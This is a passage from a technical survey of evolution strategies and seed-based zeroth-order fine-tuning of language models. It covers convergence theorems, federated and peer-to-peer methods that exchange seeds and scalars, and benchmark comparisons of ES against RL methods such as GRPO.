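The error formula assumes very small perturbations. With larger ones, ES follows the gradient of the blurred objective, which may differ from the gradient at the current parameters. Sarkar and colleagues worked out how the perturbation size $\sigma$ has to change with $d$ to keep this difference small.

A Gaussian perturbation has length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so if $\sigma$ is fixed, ES tests models farther from the current one as $d$ grows. Their Theorem 1 requires $\sigma$ to shrink faster than $d^{-1/2}$, which makes this length go to zero. The average ES update then converges to the true gradient, with an error that shrinks like $(\sigma\sqrt{d})^{\beta}$, where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the gradient changes.

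The theorem makes three main assumptions. The gradient must change smoothly within some fixed distance of the current parameters. Further away, the reward may jump, but neither it nor its gradient can grow faster than a polynomial. Finally, the norms of the parameter vector and the gradient must not grow with $d$.

If $\sigma$ shrinks exactly in proportion to $d^{-1/2}$, the update still settles down, but it can include effects of third and higher odd derivatives. If $\sigma$ shrinks more slowly, the gap can grow without limit. Consider the reward

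$$F(x) = x_2 + \tfrac12\,x_1\,(x_3^2 + \dots + x_d^2).$$

When all parameters are zero, the gradient is 1 along $x_2$ and 0 along every other coordinate. But perturbing the parameters makes the squares positive, so the average ES update also has a component of about $\sigma^2 d/2$ along $x_1$. If $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is 0.1, this component is 0.005 and hardly matters. If $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is 1, it is 0.5. With 7 billion parameters and $\sigma = 0.001$, it is 3,500, so ES moves almost entirely in the wrong direction.

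Dailey and colleagues successfully trained their 7-billion-parameter model with this $\sigma$, which is about 84 times $d^{-1/2}$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes a limit as models grow and shows only that some rewards cause divergence. The theorem's assumption about the length of the parameter vector may also fit this model poorly. If a typical weight has magnitude 0.02, the model's parameter vector has length 1,700, and a perturbation of length 84 is a change of 5%.

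In practice, smaller perturbations can make training worse. When Dailey and colleagues reduced $\sigma$ to 0.00025 or 0.0001, more of the perturbed models beat the original, but training made much less progress. The reward varies irregularly over very short distances, and this variation hides the slope when perturbations are small. The perturbations ranked mostly the same at small and large sizes, so the larger ones still contained useful information about direction.

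Sarkar and colleagues prove a similar theorem for EGGROLL, their faster version of ES, which builds each perturbation of a weight matrix from two much thinner matrices. Under stricter smoothness conditions, its update also converges to the gradient, even when each thin matrix is a single column. This could greatly reduce the work of rebuilding perturbations. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, but building a perturbation from two single columns takes only 8,192 random numbers.

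Both theorems describe an average over infinitely many perturbations. They say nothing about the sampling error of $(d-1)/n$, which remains however small $\sigma$ is.

### What more workers can buy

If each worker tests one direction per round, doubling the number of workers halves the squared error. The effect on training time depends on the effective rank. Suppose the effective rank is 100 and training with exact gradients would take 625 steps. With the best learning rate for each number of workers, the formula gives the following totals.

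| Workers | Rounds | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63,750 | 63,750 |
| 10 | 6,938 | 69,375 |
| 100 | 1,256 | 125,625 |
| 1,000 | 688 | 688,125 |

Ten workers finish about nine times sooner than one and run only slightly more trials in total. Going from 100 workers to 1,000 cuts the number of rounds by less than half and takes more than five times as many trials. Extra workers help most when the number of workers is small compared with the effective rank.

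Exchanging only scalars saves bandwidth but requires more arithmetic. With 100 workers, the scalars for the whole run take up about half a megabyte, while a single gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. Each trial needs two forward passes, which take about two thirds as much arithmetic as computing a gradient, but the run needs so many trials that even the single worker in the table does 68 times the arithmetic of the gradient run. The 100 workers together do 134 times as much.

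Several experiments fit this tradeoff. In brief tests, Malladi and colleagues found that one direction per step was most efficient, as the table predicts for a single machine that runs its trials in sequence. Chaubard and colleagues trained small recurrent networks from scratch with a fixed computing budget and got similar final losses with 64, 256 and 1,024 directions per step. On Sudoku, Dailey and colleagues found that the gain per update levelled off at about 30 perturbations. But they kept the learning rate fixed, and their equation allows a higher rate with a larger population, so 30 need not be the limit on useful workers.

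The form of the reward also affects how many workers a run needs. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes runs with right-or-wrong rewards that collapsed with a population of two. Turning off reward normalization alone prevented the collapse, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. A likely reason is that normalizing two different rewards always gives weights of +1 and −1, so a difference of one correct answer moves the model as far as a difference of hundreds.

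The table's effective rank of 100 is an assumption. Malladi and colleagues' theorem assumes a low effective rank, and Liang and colleagues did not measure the full range of curvatures in their models. Earlier studies of other neural networks found many curvatures near zero and a few large ones, but across billions of directions, even curvatures near zero may add up to a high effective rank. The effective rank could also rise during training as the model moves away from its starting point, or be higher for tasks that differ more from the pre-training text.

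The smoothness assumptions are equally uncertain for large transformers. A count of correct answers changes in jumps, and Dailey and colleagues had to treat its irregular variation as random noise to fit it into their equations. Sarkar and colleagues support their conditions with results for very wide networks, which become nearly linear in their parameters. A transformer may not be close to linear in this sense during fine-tuning.

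## Experiments that count the bytes

Several controlled studies have measured both the network traffic and the accuracy of fine-tuning with seeds and scalars. The earlier ones used federated learning, in which a server coordinates clients, such as phones or hospital computers, that keep their data local. Only a few clients take part in each round, so a client often returns with an outdated model.

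### A fixed pool of seeds

A client that joins late can take hours or days to catch up. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers 30 rounds with 50 clients each, and each client makes 200 updates per round with fresh seeds. A client that joins at the end has to replay 300,000 updates. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this takes over 60 hours on an Apple M2 laptop chip and over 5 hours on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre GPU.

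Their method, FedKSeed, draws every perturbation from a pool of $K$ seeds that stays the same throughout training. For each seed, the server keeps a running total of the slopes that clients have measured along its perturbation. Updates with the same seed then merge into one. If seed 7 comes up three times with slopes 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, a client rebuilds the perturbation once and weights it by the total, −0.2. With $a_j$ for the total of seed $j$ and $\epsilon_j$ for its perturbation, the current model is

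$$\theta = \theta_0 - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j\,\epsilon_j.$$

With 4,096 seeds, a client rebuilds at most 4,096 perturbations, however long training has run. Rebuilding all of them takes about 50 minutes on the M2 and 4 minutes on the V100 at the speeds above.

In each round, a client exchanges 17,988 bytes with the server. This is exactly the size of 4,096 totals and 200 seed-slope pairs at 4 bytes per number, plus a 4-byte seed that generates the pool. Exchanging the full model takes 12.76 gigabytes.

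A fixed pool limits training to combinations of 4,096 directions in a space of 3 billion dimensions. Qin and colleagues found that using too few seeds made the results worse, and that using too many could too, because training then had fewer steps to find a good weight for each seed. Between 1,024 and 4,096 seeds worked best for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning needs only a small number of directions.

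In the main test of FedKSeed, each of 738 clients held the data for one language task, and 5% of the clients took part in each of 40 rounds. The model was then tested on 119 other tasks and scored with Rouge-L, which measures how much a generated answer overlaps with a reference answer. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 with FedKSeed, 28.1 with LoRA and 27.9 with full gradient fine-tuning. A version with unlimited seeds, which sent whole models, scored 30.2, so limiting the seeds to a fixed pool lowered the score only slightly. Full gradient fine-tuning should normally do at least as well as a method that estimates the same gradient from random trials. The gradient runs may have had poor settings or overfitted to each client's single task, so these scores are weak evidence that FedKSeed learns better.

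### Averaging slopes instead of models

Clients often make several updates before they report to the server, so their copies of the model drift apart. *Achieving Dimension-Free Communication in Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeComFL, which handles this with four steps per round.

1. The server picks a few clients and sends them the seeds and average slopes from every round they missed. Each client uses these to rebuild the current model.
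2. The server sends all of them the same new seeds.
3. Each client measures the slope along each perturbation on its own data and updates its copy as it goes. It then restores the model it had at the start of the round and sends its slopes to the server.
4. The server averages the clients' slopes for each seed and stores the result.

Since the clients share perturbations, averaging their slopes has the same effect as averaging their updates. If two clients measure slopes of 0.4 and 0.2 along $\epsilon$, their average update is $0.3\,\epsilon$ times the learning rate. The clients must restore the old model because the next rebuild only works if they all start from the same parameters.

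Sharing perturbations also means that adding clients averages out differences between their data but doesn't test more directions. In the second theorem of Li and colleagues, the largest safe learning rate depends on the effective rank and the number of perturbations, but not on the number of clients. In Algorithm 2 of Salimans and colleagues, each worker tests its own perturbation, so adding workers does test more directions.

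Li and colleagues tested DeComFL on the 125-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of OPT, an older family of language models from Meta. Two of eight clients took part in each round, with 10 perturbations per step. On the larger model, the server and one client exchanged 0.24 to 1.8 megabytes over a whole run. The figure was 1.27 to 5.08 terabytes for FedAvg, the standard method in which clients train with gradients and exchange whole models.

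DeComFL matched FedAvg at judging whether a film review was positive (90.8% against 90.4%) but did worse on the other five tasks, averaging 68.4% over all six compared with 72.6% for FedAvg. The widest gap was on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. DeComFL scored 56.1% and FedAvg 65.8%, while guessing would score about 50%. The main comparison leaves out LoRA, which would have greatly reduced the gradient traffic.

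Later federated methods kept the same basic exchange. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZO-COSMO*, mention MEERKAT, which also rebuilds updates from seeds and scalars at a server, and FeedSign, in which clients use one bit each to vote on the sign of the slope. Reducing a message from a few bytes to one bit saves little in practice, because the packet header takes about 40 bytes anyway. The number of trials and the work of rebuilding updates remain larger burdens, and all of these methods still depend on a server.

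### Why gossip breaks the seed format

Peer-to-peer training has no server, so each worker communicates only with its neighbours in the network. The usual approach is gossip averaging, in which each worker repeatedly replaces its model with an average of its own and its neighbours' models. Information spreads a little further with each exchange.

An averaged model no longer fits into one seed and one scalar. Suppose two neighbours start from the same model $\theta$ and update it to $\theta + 0.2\,\epsilon_1$ and $\theta + 0.4\,\epsilon_2$. Their average is $\theta + 0.1\,\epsilon_1 + 0.2\,\epsilon_2$. To send this in one message, they would need a seed that generates a multiple of $0.1\,\epsilon_1 + 0.2\,\epsilon_2$. There are only about 4 billion 32-bit seeds, so such a seed almost certainly doesn't exist, and searching for a close match would be impractical.

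The workers could instead send a list of all the seeds that went into a model, each with its current weight. These lists would still be much smaller than the model, but gossip keeps changing the weights. For example, four workers might form a ring, each averaging its model equally with its two neighbours' models. If worker A makes an update, the weights change as follows.

| | A | B | C (opposite A) | D |
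|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before gossip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one exchange | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| After two exchanges | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

The weights approach 1/4 but take many exchanges to settle. Whenever an update's weight changes, the worker has to rebuild that update's perturbation to correct its model. After 5,000 rounds with 16 workers, a worker could have 80,000 old updates to correct at every exchange. *SeedFlood* therefore replaces gossip with flooding.

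### Flooding and cheaper rebuilding

In flooding, a worker that receives a new message applies the update and forwards the message unchanged to its neighbours. It ignores later copies. On a ring of 16 workers, a message takes eight hops to reach the opposite side. Every worker then has the same 16 seeds and scalars and computes the same update, as if all the workers were directly connected.

Each worker must still rebuild every other worker's perturbation, so with $n$ workers and $d$ parameters, each worker's computation is proportional to $nd$. SeedFlood reduces this computation by giving the perturbations a structure that makes them easy to add up.

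For each $d_1 \times d_2$ weight matrix, the workers use a shared seed to generate two thin random matrices, $U$ of size $d_1 \times r$ and $V$ of size $d_2 \times r$. A perturbation is the outer product of one column of $U$ and one column of $V$, which is the same size as the weight matrix. The seed in a message determines which two columns to use, so there are $r^2$ possible perturbations for each weight matrix.

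To combine the messages, a worker starts with an $r \times r$ table of zeros, called $A$, and adds each scalar to the entry for its pair of columns. For example, with $r=2$, suppose three messages contain 0.3 for columns (1, 2), −0.1 for columns (2, 1) and 0.2 for columns (1, 2). Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the whole update is $UAV^\top$. The worker builds one full-sized matrix regardless of the number of messages, so the work is proportional to $n + rd$.

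With 16 workers and $r = 32$, $rd$ is larger than $nd$. But GPUs multiply matrices very efficiently, and the workers no longer generate billions of random numbers for each message. In a test with 16 messages and a 2.7-billion-parameter model, *SeedFlood* reports that applying the updates took 28 milliseconds, compared with 1,432 milliseconds when the worker rebuilt them as in MeZO. The program moves part of the work into the next forward pass, but the whole step still fell from 2.5 seconds to 0.9 seconds.

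These perturbations cover far fewer directions than ordinary ones, but the workers can draw new matrices $U$ and $V$ from time to time to reach other directions. In a test on a single machine with the same 2.7-billion-parameter model, the restricted perturbations gave about the same average accuracy as MeZO's.

### A bound without a network term

The convergence theorem for SeedFlood limits the average squared gradient over a run. Apart from constant factors and a small error from the finite size of the perturbations, the limit is

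$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha T} + \tilde L\,\alpha\left(\frac{v^2}{nb} + \frac{h^2}{qn}\right).$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is how far the loss can fall from its starting value, $T$ is the number of updates and $b$ is the batch size. $\tilde L$ is an upper bound on the curvature, $v^2$ measures the noise from using small batches, $h^2$ measures how much the workers' data differ, and $q = r^2$ is the number of available directions. Adding workers reduces both noise terms.

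Bounds for gossip usually contain another term that grows when the network is poorly connected, because the workers measure slopes at different models. With complete flooding, all workers have the same model before each trial. Training is then mathematically identical to running $n$ trials per update on one machine, so the shape of the network cannot affect the result.

The bound still depends on the size of the model, because $\tilde L$ is 16 times the curvature limit of the original loss, multiplied by the number of entries in the weight matrix. The safe learning rate shrinks as that number grows. The bound is also stated in updates rather than hours, so it leaves out the extra time messages take to cross a larger ring.

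### Kilobytes against gigabytes

The main *SeedFlood* experiment simulated a ring of 16 clients. It used OPT-1.3B on six tasks and Alibaba's newer Qwen3-1.7B on two reading tasks in which the model writes its answer. Each task had 1,024 training examples, split equally among the clients. The gradient methods ran for 500 steps with an exchange every five, and SeedFlood ran for 5,000 updates.

The table gives the traffic over one link for the whole run on OPT-1.3B and the average change in score over all eight tasks, relative to dense gradient training. The last column is the time this traffic would take at 100 megabits per second. FFA-LoRA trains only one of LoRA's two small matrices, and the compressed version sends only the largest 1% of the changes.

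| Method | Traffic per link | Relative score | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense gradients, gossip | 526.3 GB | 0% | 11.7 hours |
| LoRA gradients, gossip | 629.1 MB | −0.6% | 50 seconds |
| FFA-LoRA gradients, gossip | 314.6 MB | −1.5% | 25 seconds |
| Compressed FFA-LoRA, gossip | 9.4 MB | −6.0% | 0.75 seconds |
| Zeroth-order, gossip | 5.26 TB | −5.6% | 4.9 days |
| SeedFlood | 400 KB | −3.4% | 0.03 seconds |

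SeedFlood sent about a millionth as much data as dense gradient training. It scored 4% lower than dense training on OPT-1.3B and 1.1% lower on Qwen3-1.7B. It scored higher than the gossip version of zeroth-order training, which sent whole models, so flooding's smaller messages did not lower accuracy.

The LoRA rows are a more relevant comparison for anyone with an ordinary internet connection. LoRA with gradients came closer to dense training than SeedFlood did, and its traffic for the entire run would take less than a minute to send. By the operation counts given earlier, SeedFlood's full run also took about 13 times as much arithmetic as dense gradient training, because it had ten times as many updates and twice the batch size.

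Some of the differences in score are probably due to chance. The shape of the network should not affect SeedFlood, so its scores on a 16-client grid should be about the same as on the ring. But on MultiRC, a reading task, it scored 63.7% on the ring and 61.9% on the grid. Differences of one or two points between methods on a single task therefore mean little. The gap on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, is harder to attribute to chance. Dense training scored 71.8% on that task and SeedFlood scored 63.2%.

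The 400 kilobytes amount to 5 bytes for each of the 80,000 messages, so they cannot include packet headers. Adding a separate 40-byte header to every message would bring the total to 3.6 megabytes, which is still small.

### From 16 clients to 128

*SeedFlood* then increased the ring to 128 clients but kept the total training data at 1,024 examples, so each client had only eight. These experiments used smaller models, OPT-125M and Qwen3-0.6B. The table compares SeedFlood with FFA-LoRA gossip, the strongest gradient method at 128 clients.

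| Task | SeedFlood, 16 clients | SeedFlood, 128 clients | FFA-LoRA, 16 clients | FFA-LoRA, 128 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 84.6 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| RTE (entailment) | 54.2 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 60.7 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 82.9 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 70.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 69.5 |

SeedFlood improved with more clients, while gradient gossip got worse, and the number of updates shows the same pattern. With 16 clients, SeedFlood needed 3 to 5 times as many updates as the gradient LoRA methods to reach a target loss. This gap narrowed as the ring grew, and SeedFlood eventually needed fewer updates, partly because some gradient runs failed to reach the target within 10,000 steps. The target was the best loss SeedFlood had reached with 16 clients, so the test doesn't show which method could reach the lowest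 loss.

SeedFlood with 128 clients did about as well as gradient LoRA with 16. If the data could be moved freely, someone with 128 machines could get a similar model by running gradient LoRA on 16 of them. SeedFlood has a clearer advantage when the data have to stay on many separate machines.

Even then, the gradient method might do better with a different averaging method. A ring is a difficult network for gossip, and the clients exchanged their adapters only once every five steps. They could have computed an exact average by passing partial sums around the ring, which sends about twice the adapter's size over each link. For the LoRA adapter of OPT-1.3B, that is around 13 megabytes per exchange, or about one second at 100 megabits per second. The experiments did not test this, so they show that exact agreement helps in large networks, but not that it requires seeds and scalars.

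The largest test was on Qwen3-8B, which a ring of 32 clients trained to follow instructions using about 27,000 examples. Every method took the same 159 steps. The share of test prompts where the model followed every instruction rose from 46.4% to 51.8% with SeedFlood, 51.1% with FFA-LoRA gradients and 50.3% with the compressed version. The differences between the methods are within the variation between repeated runs. SeedFlood sent 0.04 megabytes per client, and FFA-LoRA sent 183. This is the strongest result for SeedFlood because it matched gradient training without taking extra steps, although all three methods improved only modestly on the original model.

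### Sending a few parameter values

ZO-COSMO goes back to averaging between neighbours but sends only a small part of the model. In each round, a shared seed selects $q$ parameters. The workers perturb and update only these, then send the new values to their neighbours, who average them with their own. Every worker can tell from the seed which parameters the values belong to, so the messages don't need to list their positions.

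Leaving out the positions saves a lot of communication. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They used a LoRA adapter with 2.52 million parameters, where each position takes 22 bits and each value 32. With a limit of 26.2 megabits (about 3.3 megabytes) per link, ZO-COSMO completed 100 rounds, while a method that chose random parameters and sent their positions completed 59. Over ten runs, ZO-COSMO averaged 65.4% and the other method 61.8%.

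This advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues let the other method derive its positions from seeds too. This control could then complete 100 rounds with the same traffic and averaged 66.5%. It beat ZO-COSMO by 1.1 points, which is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% interval runs from 5.9 points in favour of the control to 3.7 in favour of ZO-COSMO. The saving therefore came from using seeds to identify the parameters, and the experiment found no accuracy benefit from making all workers choose the same ones.

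All these scores are low for a task where guessing gets about half the answers right. Runs of 1,540 rounds on four workers reached 74% to 78%, so the comparison at 100 rounds covers an early stage of training.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with flooding on a small mathematical test problem. With 8 workers, flooding was competitive. With 64, it used up the traffic limit after 160 rounds, while a version of ZO-COSMO that averages in pairs completed 1,950 rounds and got much closer to the solution. In flooding, every link must carry a message from every worker, so the traffic grows with the size of the network.

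The result is unlikely to carry over to language models. The test problem had only 20 parameters, so each value sent was a twentieth of the solution. In the Qwen2-7B experiment, ZO-COSMO sent about 8,192 values, or 33 kilobytes, over each link in each round. Flooding with 8-byte messages would need about 4,000 workers to produce that much traffic.

### Computing gradients but sending scalars

Clients with enough memory for backpropagation can combine gradients with small messages. Ferret, the method of Shu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Ferret*, has each client take a few ordinary gradient steps on its own data. The total change to the parameters, $\Delta$, is as large as the model. The client then uses a seed to generate $K$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and measures how far $\Delta$ goes along each one:

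$$\gamma_k = \frac{v_k \cdot \Delta}{\rho K},$$

where $\rho$ is a known constant that corrects for the length of the directions. It sends one seed and the $K$ numbers. The other clients rebuild an approximation of the change by adding up $\gamma_k v_k$.

The approximation has the same kind of error as an ES estimate from $K$ directions, but the amount of computation per number differs. A client that measures slopes with forward passes needs two passes per direction, or 8,192 for 4,096 directions. With backpropagation, it gets all 4,096 numbers from the same few gradient steps and only has to compute the products with the random directions.

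Shu and colleagues report that FedKSeed needed 6 times as much computation and 3.3 times as many rounds as Ferret to reach a comparable score with a 3-billion-parameter model. Ferret sent about a millionth as much data as FedAvg. They also reduced the computation needed to rebuild updates by dividing the parameters into blocks with separate random directions.

EvoFed, an earlier method by Rahimi and colleagues, looks more like an evolution strategy. Each client trains with gradients, then generates a set of randomly perturbed models from shared seeds. It sends the distance between its trained model and each perturbed one. These distances contain the same information as Ferret's products, because

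$$\|\Delta - \sigma\epsilon\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 - 2\sigma\,\Delta\cdot\epsilon + \sigma^2\|\epsilon\|^2,$$

and only the middle term depends on how well the perturbation matches the change.

Both methods give up the main practical benefits of training without gradients. Qin and colleagues reject EvoFed for large models on personal devices because backpropagation needs too much memory. In their tests, full gradient training of the 3-billion-parameter model took 39.1 gigabytes and FedKSeed took 7.8. These methods also can't directly use a reward that only marks an answer right or wrong. But Ferret shows that clients that can run backpropagation don't need zeroth-order training to keep messages small.

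### Delays and lost messages

All of these experiments counted bytes without sending them between distant sites. The *SeedFlood* runs placed all the simulated clients on two or four GPUs, and the workers in ZO-COSMO's language-model tests were also simulated. The results do not include the effects of slow or dropped connections, or of machines running at different speeds.

Network delay matters more when clients exchange seeds and scalars than when they exchange LoRA gradients, because there are more rounds and each message may need several hops. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, a message needs 0.4 seconds to reach everyone on a ring of 16 clients, so the delay over 5,000 updates adds up to 33 minutes. On a ring of 128 clients, it adds up to 4.4 hours. The gradient LoRA run in the first table sends over a thousand times as much data, but it has only 100 exchanges, all between direct neighbours.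 At the same delay per hop and 100 megabits per second, its delays and transfers together take about 55 seconds.

Workers could wait less by continuing before every message has arrived. On a 32-client ring with OPT-125M, *SeedFlood* found no visible loss of accuracy when messages travelled only four hops per update and took four updates to reach the far side. Networks with more connections would need fewer hops.

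With flooding, if one worker never receives a seed and scalar that all the others apply, its model stays different from theirs. To correct this, the workers would have to compare their logs and resend whatever is missing. Gossip would gradually reduce the difference, since the workers keep averaging their models.

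## How well evolution strategies fine-tune language models

Most experiments that measured the bytes exchanged used short tasks with known answers, such as classifying film reviews. ES may be more useful when the model writes out its reasoning and a program checks only the final answer. Researchers usually train on such rewards with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes several answers to each question and backpropagation makes the better ones more likely. The two most common versions are PPO, which trains a second model to predict the reward, and GRPO, which compares each answer with the average for the same question. If ES worked as well as RL, workers could train on these rewards without exchanging gradients.

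### Countdown with a population of 30

Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). They trained all the parameters of seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. For each update, 30 perturbed models answered the same 200 puzzles. After 500 updates, the models had written 3 million answers, and the RL runs stopped after the same number of answers. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 new puzzles that each model solved. The GRPO column shows the best of three versions, and Dr.GRPO is a variant that leaves out some of GRPO's normalization.

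| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

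ES did best on every model. With 2,000 puzzles, its 0.9-point lead on the smallest model could be due to chance, but its leads of 9 to 17 points on the larger Qwen models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama are too big to be explained by chance.

These results could still partly reflect weak RL runs. On the smallest Qwen model, the three versions of GRPO scored 0.3%, 0.5% and 13.0%, so the choice of GRPO version mattered far more than the choice between GRPO and ES. Qiu and colleagues list a search over settings for PPO and two of the GRPO versions. For Dr.GRPO and the remaining GRPO version, which were usually the strongest, they describe only the standard settings for maths problems. ES used the same settings for all seven models, which would help scattered volunteers who could not easily repeat a run many times to tune it.

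Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES did better because of where the randomness enters. RL explores by choosing each token partly at random, so a long answer gets one reward for hundreds of random choices. The perturbed models in ES always pick the most likely token, so the perturbation is the only random choice behind each answer. The team has no direct evidence yet that this explains the difference.

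### Harder maths and puzzles

The lead over RL disappeared on standard maths tests. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, again with a population of 30, and compared it with models that other teams had trained with RL and released. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the original model, two of the RL models and three ES checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training).

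| Test | Before training | SimpleRL-Zero (GRPO) | Oat-Zero (Dr.GRPO) | ES checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 to 33.3 |
| Minerva | 8.8 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 32.0 to 33.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.5 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 39.7 to 41.2 |
| AMC | 43.4 | 53.0 | 62.7 | 54.2 to 62.7 |
| MATH500 | 53.0 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 76.6 to 80.6 |

ES greatly improved the model and came close to the best RL results. But the team had no validation set and picked the ES checkpoints by their scores on these same tests, which makes the results look better than they would be on new problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 20.0% and 33.3% is four answers.

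Two further experiments had no RL baseline. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with 32 perturbations and 2,500 updates improved from about 2% to 69.5% according to the main results, or 66.5% according to the appendix. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles that the team converted to grids of numbers, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.2% to 29.5% with 50 perturbations and 1,500 updates. These results show that a small population can improve a model on tasks it almost always failed before, but they don't show that RL would have done worse.

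### Thousands of perturbations in one forward pass

A GPU runs a language model most efficiently when it processes many answers together, because it loads each weight from memory once and uses it for all of them. Ordinary ES loses much of this benefit because every perturbed model has different weights. Programs like Qiu et al.'s keep the GPU busy by having each perturbed model write hundreds of answers.

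EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues that builds perturbations from thin matrices, can use a different perturbation for every answer. Let $M$ be a weight matrix, $u$ the input to that layer, and $A$ and $B$ the thin matrices, each with $r$ columns. The perturbed output is

$$\left(M + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}AB^\top\right)u = Mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}A\,(B^\top u).$$

The first term uses the original weights, so the GPU can compute it for all the perturbed models in one large multiplication. Only the second term differs between them, and it is cheap. Take

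$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad u=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \sigma = 0.1.$$

The shared output $Mu$ is $(3, 7)$. The product $B^\top u$ is 3, so the correction is $0.1 \times 3 \times (1,-1) = (0.3, -0.3)$ and the perturbed output is $(3.3, 6.7)$. The program never has to build the perturbed matrix. With a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and single columns, the shared term takes 16.8 million multiplications and the correction takes about 8,000.

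Sarkar and colleagues found that EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference, over a hundred times faster than ordinary ES with large populations. Each perturbation is very simple, but the update adds up thousands of them, so it can change the matrix in any direction. When models were trained from scratch on 16 games and control tasks, EGGROLL did better than ordinary ES on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two.

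Most of EGGROLL's language-model tests used RWKV-7, a recurrent model. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary while it writes, whereas a transformer stores data for every token so far, so a GPU can fit more answers at once with RWKV-7. On Countdown, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one GPU, EGGROLL ran 1,024 answers in parallel and GRPO ran 64. In the same amount of time, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. In that test, EGGROLL ran 8,192 answers in parallel and completed 260 updates, while GRPO ran 256 answers in parallel and completed 340 updates.

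With 32 GPUs and 12 hours, EGGROLL raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 and from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025. On HMMT 2025, another maths competition, accuracy rose only from 11% to 13%. Sarkar and colleagues did not run GRPO on this model because the optimizer needed too much memory. LoRA would have reduced that memory, so gradient training may still have been possible on the same machines.

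The choice of model probably helped EGGROLL. On Qwen transformers, the team reports performance similar to GRPO's rather than better. Transformers are far more common, so similar performance is the safer expectation for most users.

### Searching only the strengths of an adapter

ESSA, by Korotyshova and colleagues (2025), searches over fewer parameters instead. As Sarkar and colleagues describe it, ESSA starts with LoRA adapters already trained with gradients on example answers. It splits each adapter matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The search changes only these strengths.

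This leaves very few numbers to search, for example 3,200 if 200 matrices had 16 strengths each. With so few parameters, ESSA can use CMA-ES, a version of ES that learns which combinations of parameters to vary together. CMA-ES needs a table of about 10 million entries for 3,200 parameters, but would need 64 billion billion entries for 8 billion parameters.

ESSA matched GRPO on maths problems in much less time, according to the same summary. But it can only strengthen or weaken patterns that gradient training has already found, so the first stage needs backpropagation and suitable example answers. Seeds also matter less here, because a perturbation of 3,200 numbers takes only 6.4 kilobytes at 2 bytes each, and workers could send the numbers themselves.

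### When both trials get the same score

With all-or-nothing rewards, the two trials in a mirrored pair can solve the same number of problems. Their difference is then zero and the pair adds nothing to the update. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* gives a formula for how often this happens. Let each trial answer $B$ problems with an accuracy of $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two trials' correct answers. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2Bp(1-p)(1-\rho)}$ problems. Approximating it by a bell curve and taking the height at zero gives the probability of a tie:

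$$q \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}}.$$

For Qwen2.5-7B on 16 GSM8K problems, with $p = 0.64$ and $\rho = 0.63$, the formula predicts a tie in 24% of pairs. In a test with 200 pairs, 22% tied. Across 12 combinations of model and batch size, the average error was 2 percentage points.

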